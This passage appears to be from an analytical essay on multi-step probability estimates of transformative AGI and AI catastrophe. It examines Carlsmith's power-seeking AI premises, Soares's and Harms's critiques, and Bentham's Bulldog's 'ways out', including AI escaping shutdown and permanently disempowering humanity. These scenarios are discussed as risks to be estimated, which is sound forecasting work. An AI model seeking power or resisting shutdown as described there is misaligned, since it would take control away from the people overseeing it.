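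Learning time and several other steps therefore matter much less if the algorithms come early. Companies would have more years to build chip factories, and a war would have to cause a longer delay to prevent transformative AGI by 2043. The paper acknowledges this for derailments, advising readers who expect transformative AGI within five or ten years to lower their estimates of those risks substantially. But its table has only one probability for the algorithms, which covers invention in 2028 as well as in 2042. As in the example of a fast and a slow world used against Marcus's calculation, the steps share a hidden cause, here the date of the invention.

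Whether the list needs a step for robots depends on the definition of transformative AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that about 90% of workers earn less than $25 an hour and that few of the better-paid jobs are entirely electronic, so an AGI without a body would change less than people expect. They calculate that a $200,000 robot that lasts 20,000 hours would add only $10 an hour to the cost of labour. Doing a tenth of the world's work might take 40 million new robots a year. They tell readers who think robots are unnecessary to set that step's probability to 100%.

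The critic thought AI would first automate research, which would then produce the robots. He also thought a sufficiently capable AI could manage with existing robot bodies. The author doubted this, because people around the world would gladly operate robots remotely for $1 an hour, yet companies hardly ever employ them to do so. That is good evidence that the robots of 2023 were a bottleneck. The author also said the paper's probabilities would have been higher for a looser target, such as AI as smart as people or AI that more than doubles the world economy. A reader who is mainly worried about what a very capable AI could do from inside a data centre needs the probability of a different event from the one the paper estimates.

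### How far the product moves

The next table changes only the steps that critics disputed and keeps the authors' figures for everything else.

| Change | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Robots not required | 0.7% |
| Enough chips and electricity certain | 0.9% |
| Fast learning certain | 1.0% |
| Cheap running costs raised from 16% to 50% | 1.2% |
| Fast learning certain and robots not required | 1.7% |
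| Cheap running costs certain | 2.5% |
| Fast learning and cheap running costs certain | 6.2% |
| Fast learning, cheap running costs and enough chips certain | 14% |
| All of these, and robots not required | 23% |

No single change raises the estimate above 2.5%, which supports the authors' claim that their conclusion survives most disagreements about one step. They found that even doubling every technical probability, capped at 100%, and removing the risk of deliberate delay barely raises the estimate above 10%. But critics who think the technical steps are correlated would change several at once. If low running costs almost guaranteed fast learning and enough chips, for example, all three probabilities would change together.

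Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that readers who think several steps will succeed or fail together should keep the least likely one and set the others to 100%. Doing this for learning speed, running costs and chips gives 2.2%, and doing it for all five technical steps gives 6%. Both are well above 0.4% but below the judges' lowest estimate. To get a much higher answer, a reader has to dispute the 16% for running costs or add the routes the paper left out.

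The authors' forecasting record isn't enough to show whether the method works. Sanders had won prizes in several forecasting competitions, and the critic asked how similar those questions were to this one. The examples in the reply included the efficiency of solar cells and the date of drone deliveries, and most had horizons of months to years. Sanders advised against putting much weight on them.

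### The comparison with AI 2027

After AI 2027 came out, a participant in an online discussion pointed to the paper as a similar exercise with a very different result. Another called it an example of the multiple-stage fallacy, saying it wrongly treated the steps as uncorrelated. A third said this was unfair because the authors had explicitly estimated each step given the earlier ones, so they had made no formal error. In his view, calling it a fallacy meant only that the accuser disagreed with the probabilities and was guessing, without evidence, at why the authors had chosen them.

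The critic replied that calling the numbers conditional did not make them so. He argued that once the algorithms existed, companies would use them to speed up research on software and chips, so 40% for fast learning and 16% for low running costs were far too low. He also suspected that the authors had worked backwards from their conclusion. But they write in the paper that they had expected an answer below 10% and were surprised to get a fraction of 1%.

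The third participant was right that the authors had not assumed independence. But critics had already found specific faults in the estimate in 2023, so the dispute was about more than opinion. One author had accepted that the war estimate was perhaps too tied to the present, and that the list gave no explicit probability to events that would speed up AI. Readers can assess both points without guessing what the authors were thinking.

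The two forecasts also concern different events. AI 2027's first milestone is a superhuman coder, which could exist in 2027 even if robots remained expensive in 2043. Someone could accept both that milestone and the 0.4%, but only by rejecting AI 2027's prediction that such coders would greatly speed up everything else. The author made a similar point in 2023, when he told the critic that their biggest disagreement was probably about how fast AI would improve itself.

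### What later evidence bears on

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give two main reasons to expect slow self-improvement. Steam engines, electricity and chip-design software all helped produce more of themselves without causing sudden, explosive growth. They also think willingness to spend limits research on AI and chips more than a shortage of clever people does. METR's 2026 estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress is evidence against the second reason, at least for software, though the estimate is very uncertain.

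If METR is right, the estimates for algorithms, learning speed and running costs are all too low. A reader who shared the AI Futures Project's roughly even odds of artificial general intelligence before 2028 would have to raise the paper's estimate for algorithms by 2043 well above 60%. But even if all three steps were certain, the paper's other estimates would still limit the product to about 10%, because faster software doesn't directly build robots, chip factories or power plants.

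The paper's $25 target is the cost of an hour of work from an AI that can do nearly any job. In the discussion about AI 2027, one participant suggested that AI had already reached this target, at least for matching a 90th-percentile person at most intellectual tasks, but a cheap system that can do only some jobs doesn't meet it. Such a system is still relevant to the paper's even spread of probability over ten brackets for computing needs, half of which assume that an AGI needs more computing than a human brain. The more skilled work AI does with a tiny fraction of the brain's computing, the harder it is to justify giving those five brackets as much weight as the others.

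## Five- and six-step estimates of AI catastrophe

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied the probabilities of ten steps to estimate how soon transformative AGI will arrive. Others have used shorter lists to estimate the chance of AI catastrophe. A six-step estimate from 2021 came to about 5%, and a later five-step one came to 2.6%. Critics who think catastrophe is far more likely attributed both results to the multiple-stage fallacy, although both estimates use conditional probabilities and both authors knew about the fallacy.

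### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith (2021) made the six-step estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* while he was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, the foundation whose contest Allyn-Feuer and Sanders later entered. He examined one danger, that people lose control of AI systems that seek power in pursuit of the wrong goals. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make plans and understand what they could do with power over people. He called them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

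Each premise in the table is about the period up to 2070 and assumes that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
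| Some systems in use do seek power this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

The 5% is the probability of one kind of catastrophe by 2070. It excludes deliberate misuse of AI and accounts for a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build APS systems by then. If someone can, Carlsmith's figures imply a risk of 7.9%.

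Carlsmith's estimate is 80% rather than higher mainly because planning and strategic awareness might turn out not to be very useful, for instance if collections of specialised systems can do the same work. An online critic mocked the 80% as the chance that anyone would try to build AI that acts on its own, and another reader pointed out that this was a misreading.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. Changing the first five premises by at most 11 points each, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, is enough to double the product to 10%. When he tried low and high figures for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, the same results as setting all six premises to 46% or to 86%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

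Carlsmith himself warned readers about the method, citing Yudkowsky's post and Kaufman's reply. He added "a percentage point or two" for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as those where someone builds APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. To check whether the number of steps mattered, he compressed the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. He also warned that a very short argument, or a direct guess at the answer, can hide how many things have to be true.

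### Soares's review

Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, reviewed the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which also contains Carlsmith's replies. He thought the report's 5% estimate was much too low. His own figures for the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

Soares then filled in all six premises quickly, to see whether the longer list would lower his answer. He got 69%, eight points lower than with three premises. He took the drop as a sign that he too had failed to correct fully for the fallacy, even though he was on his guard against it.

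His general argument is that a forecaster who wants to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Soares noted that 5% lies between the two, and worried that the report's figures were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy". This is weak evidence of the fallacy, because a sincere forecaster could have reached 5% too. But Carlsmith's three-premise version does little to answer the worry, because he deliberately made his versions consistent and admitted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

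The table shows where the two men really differ. The last column takes Carlsmith's estimate and changes only the premise in that row.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Total if only this figure changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 6.7% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 6.4% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 7.5% |
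| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% | 12.2% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 5.4% |

Changing the third and fifth premises together gives 27%, and changing all six gives 69%. Some of the gap may come from definitions, because Soares used his own idea of a dangerous AI system instead of APS. The rest comes from different beliefs about AI and governments.

The fifth premise is an example. Soares thinks that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage and yet be unable to kill everyone, so the world probably won't get a warning on that scale first. If it did, he would expect people to waste it, since governments did not stop research that makes viruses more dangerous after the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but replied that much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Chernobyl, had provoked strong reactions.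 He was also considering raising his 40% estimate for this premise, because trillion-dollar damage and a complete loss of control are probably more closely linked than he had allowed.

### Reasons for doom and reasons for survival

Carlsmith had also restated his argument as a series of reasons why humanity would be fine, with probabilities that add up to a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. He wanted to counter the feeling that it is more respectable to put low probabilities on any claim. Soares replied that this was no check on the fallacy. The catastrophe needs every premise to be true, so humanity avoids it if any one of them is false. Giving each of six premises a 50% probability therefore yields a 63 in 64 chance of avoiding it, which is the same calculation as multiplying the premises to get a 1 in 64 chance of catastrophe.

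Soares suggested an argument in which humanity survives only if several conditions hold. Perhaps it needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to sound moderate might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares did not endorse the figures. He used them to show that the final estimate can depend on whether survival or catastrophe is treated as the outcome that requires several conditions.

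Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without meeting all three requirements, for example if the technical problem is so easy that even a careless research culture can solve it. If there were a 30% chance of survival whenever at least one requirement was missing, the total chance of survival would be 46% instead of 22.5%. This is the common objection that multi-step estimates leave out other routes to the outcome, applied here to survival rather than catastrophe.

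Carlsmith thinks some arguments really do have many requirements and others don't. He thinks it makes sense to split up a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating him. When one hidden factor affects several steps, he would make that factor a premise. For Trump, he would have asked how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner. For AI, he suggested the speed of progress and the general incompetence of governments as such factors. But he doubted that everything is linked, since the difficulty of making AI safe doesn't obviously depend on when AI arrives or how well governments respond.

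### What the reviewers' answers have in common

AronT's 2023 essay, which compared a forecaster with a trader who keeps losing money, used Carlsmith's report as its main example. AronT played down alternative routes to catastrophe, arguing that most catastrophes of this kind would satisfy most of the premises. Carlsmith held a similar view and did not think that cases outside his premises made up close to half of the total probability of catastrophe. If they had made up half, the total would have been about 10%.

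AronT was more concerned about habits of thought that affect several answers at once. Someone who expects sudden jumps in ability will tend to think both that safe AI is hard to build and that unsafe AI could quickly take over, which raises their estimates for the third and fifth premises. Someone who thinks financial incentives usually outweigh caution will assign high probabilities to the second and fourth.

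To illustrate this, AronT used the answers that the report's reviewers gave to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which asked for rough probabilities on loosely defined claims. AronT converted the answers to log-odds, a scale on which moving from 90% to 99% is a large change, and calculated the correlation between the answers for each pair of premises. The correlations tended to be positive, so reviewers who gave a high probability for one premise tended to give high probabilities for others.

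AronT ran a significance test on this result but told readers to put almost no trust in it. The sample was tiny, and the test assumed that the correlations were independent, even though each of the six premises appears in five of the 15 pairs. AronT also left out one reviewer and filled in some of the figures for Soares.

A strong correlation between reviewers would matter to a reader combining their answers, though it wouldn't prove that any one of them had made a mistake. Suppose one reviewer gives all six premises 90% and another gives them all 20%. Averaging the two at each premise gives 55%, and multiplying six premises at 55% gives 2.8%. But the reviewers' own totals are 53% and almost zero, so a reader who thinks the two are equally likely to be right should estimate 27%.

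AronT's advice to move towards whoever predicted the surprises applies here, because people usually estimate the risk from AI when somebody else thinks it is high. Suppose a sceptic gives each step 40%, but allows a 10% chance that the pessimists, who give each step 95%, are right. After three steps have happened, the sceptic should think there is a 60% chance that the pessimists are right. The sceptic should then give the fourth step 73% instead of 40%.

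The size of the adjustment depends on how unusual the pessimists' prediction was. Soares gave a 100% probability to the premise that there would be strong incentives to build APS systems, and Carlsmith gave it 80%, so the appearance of those incentives would favour Soares only slightly. Proof that safe systems are much harder to build would favour Soares by more than two to one.

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith proposed a two-step argument that makes this explicit. The steps are that AGI arrives by 2070, and that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right to think catastrophe is very likely if it does. Multiplying Carlsmith's 65% for the arrival of powerful AI by a 10% chance that the pessimists are right and a 90% risk if they are gives 5.9%. That is more than his original product, even without counting any risk if the pessimists are wrong.

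### Five ways out

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*. He rejected the book's near-certainty that superintelligent AI would kill everyone and listed five things that could prevent this.

| Way out | Chance that it works if the earlier ones have failed | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
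| Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training gives them acceptable goals | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better ways to give them acceptable goals | 70% | 8.1% |
| AI does something alarming, and people shut it down in time | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

"Ordinary training" mostly means reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers reward a model for responses that people prefer. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that even at 2.6%, misaligned superintelligence (superintelligence with the wrong goals) is more likely to kill a reader than a car accident is. He estimates about an 8% chance that people will use AI in other ways to cause extinction or a permanent loss of human power.

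In the review, he anticipated the charge of multiple-stage fallacy. He agreed that people can make this mistake, but said that they also go wrong by forgetting to multiply probabilities. Each of his figures already assumes that the earlier ways of avoiding catastrophe have failed. He thought this distinguished his estimate from Silver's, because if Trump had survived three stages, he would very likely have survived the others.

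A commenter on the review asked why Bentham's Bulldog combined his estimates as if they were independent, when his mistakes would probably all be in the same direction. The multiplication is sound because his figures are conditional, but the commenter is right that his mistakes would probably be related, which could raise the overall risk. If there is an 80% chance that all five figures are correct and a 20% chance that he is too optimistic about each of the three middle ones, whose true value is 20%, then the risk is 37% in the second case and 9.4% on average.

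Bentham's Bulldog made a similar point in the review. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% and then allows a small chance that it is really 30% has to raise the estimate. His reply was that "the outside view on each step" would still leave a great deal of uncertainty about many of the steps, and so a figure near his own. (An outside view judges a case by the general record of similar cases and ignores its particular details.)

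### Harms's reply

Max Harms replied to the review at length. He is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. He agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but argued that the review makes all three mistakes Yudkowsky had described, and that telling yourself your probabilities are conditional does not make them conditional.

He mainly objects to taking the outside view at each step. Suppose that superintelligence exists in 2026 and that humanity has to survive it every year for a century. Someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might think a 99% chance of survival is reasonable for that year, and for every other year. The chance of surviving the whole century is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the chance of disaster is 63%.

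Harms expects catastrophe, so in his example the bad method gives a number he might have liked. Giving each year a 99% chance of survival ignores what 67 years of survival would reveal about the AI, even though the figure sounds cautious. If the yearly risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each year as people gained experience, the total risk would be 9.5%. The number of steps also matters as much as it did for Silver. If the forecaster gave 99% to each month instead of each year, humanity's chance of surviving the century would be about 6 in a million. A constant yearly risk is a sensible assumption for some dangers, such as earthquakes, but the assumption has to be based on knowledge of the danger.

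Harms lists three alternative routes to catastrophe: misuse by people, a gradual loss of control as AI outcompetes humans, and a single rogue AI that defeats everyone although most AI systems are well behaved. Leaving out misuse is a matter of definition, because Bentham's Bulldog had estimated it separately. The other two are real gaps in his estimate. His second and third ways out cover 82% of all possible futures, which he treats as safe from AI takeover. If only 5% of those futures ended in one of these two ways, that would add about 4 percentage points to his 2.6%.

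Harms also found that the estimate used the same evidence to support more than one step. Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for hope at the third step include reinforcement learning and training in many environments, but the estimate only reaches that step if such training has already failed. Harms asked why the two steps weren't merged into one with a 91% chance of success. Merging them doesn't change the total, but it shows how much confidence the two 70% figures imply together. Harms later added a note that much of his criticism of the second step might fail, because a reader thought Bentham's Bulldog was using "RLHF" as shorthand for all ordinary methods. If so, the second and third steps probably overlap even more.

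The fourth step drew the sharpest criticism. Harms split it into five requirements: the AI has to do something scary, people have to notice, they have to unite against it, they have to win, and they have to keep the technology banned more or less permanently. He then quoted Bentham's Bulldog's own remark that five steps at 80% each come to about one in three. This is the method Harms had just condemned, with the same round number at every step. A reader who thought each requirement 90% likely would get 59%, almost exactly the original figure.

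The next table shows how much these points would change the answer. The figures for rogue AI, shared mistakes and weaker alignment (success at giving AI acceptable goals) are invented for illustration.

| Change to the estimate | Result | What the change is about |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | – |
| Assume that someone builds superintelligence | 2.9% | Which event |
| Assume also that nobody shuts it down | 7.2% | Which event |
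| Include the 8% for other dangers | About 10% | Which event |
| The third way out adds nothing to the second | 8.6% | Double counting |
| 5% of the "safe" futures go wrong by another route | 6.7% | Missing routes |
| 20% chance that three of the figures are far too hopeful | 9.4% | Linked mistakes |
| Shutdown has a 33% chance instead of 60% | 4.4% | Governments |
| Each method of alignment has a 10% chance instead of 70% | 23% | AI |

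Most of the objections to the method, each on its own, leave the risk below 10%. To reach a much higher estimate, a critic has to argue that alignment is hard, and most of Harms's reply does so. He argues, for example, that RLHF teaches a model to please people rather than to do what is good for them, and that today's models look friendly mainly because they are too weak to do serious damage.

The rows about which event is being estimated matter because the book makes a conditional claim, that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence. Harms stresses that it was written in the hope that the world will decide not to. In his view, a warning that leads to a ban supports the book's case. He recommends replacing the five steps with two: whether people build superintelligence (counting a ban after a warning as not building it), and whether things go well if they do. Bentham's Bulldog's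 own figures imply a 7.2% risk at the second step. Harms thinks anyone who puts that risk below 5% is overconfident or uninformed, so this estimate is above his threshold.

### Many routes to ruin

Pessimists often make the opposite argument, that disaster can come about in so many ways that it is hard to avoid. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) applies this reasoning to AI that can do science and engineering. Such AI would have many advantages over people, such as speed, and any one of them might let it quickly outperform people. Soares, under the username So8res, made a broader claim in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He wrote that most possible outcomes are ruin and few are safe, and that people wrongly imagine the reverse. He put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%.

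One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum has proposed the name "reverse multiple-stage fallacy" for the corresponding error, in which a forecaster slightly overestimates the probability of each of many routes to an event and adds them up. The writer accepted that an argument with many routes can be good if the estimates are not too high. But people rarely add up the estimates. They just say that the case for disaster is "disjunctive", which hides the overestimate.

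Routes can also share a requirement, which limits how much extra routes can add to the total probability. Suppose an AI with hostile goals could take over in twenty independent ways, each with a 5% chance. The chance that at least one works is 64%. But if there is only a 20% chance that anyone builds such an AI, the chance of a takeover is 13%, and no number of extra routes could raise it above 20%. MIRI's list of advantages is about how easily AI could surpass people. Even if it proved that a hostile superintelligence would always win, Bentham's Bulldog's estimate would rise only from 2.6% to 3.2%, because that would remove only the last of his five ways out.

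Soares's broader claim doesn't have this limit, because he thinks there are many ways to fail at every stage. But if there are many separate routes to ruin, humanity must avoid all of them to survive, so his argument is a long list of requirements for survival. Ten requirements with an 80% chance each would leave humanity an 11% chance of survival, which is close to his figure, but 80% is the sort of moderate number he distrusts when Carlsmith uses it. A sceptic can ask whether all the requirements are necessary, and whether meeting the early ones would make the later ones easier to meet.

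Bentham's Bulldog gets a 97.4% chance of avoiding this catastrophe by combining moderate chances of escape at each of five steps. Anyone who says Soares inflates the probability of catastrophe by listing many ways it could happen has to explain why listing many ways to avoid it doesn't inflate the probability of survival.

One reader complained that Soares's 2022 post contained many statements of his beliefs but few mechanisms by which things would go wrong. A defender replied that it was meant for people who already knew he was pessimistic but didn't understand why he called the risk disjunctive. The defender described the post's purpose fairly, but Soares gives no probability for each route, so readers can't check whether he has counted the same danger twice.
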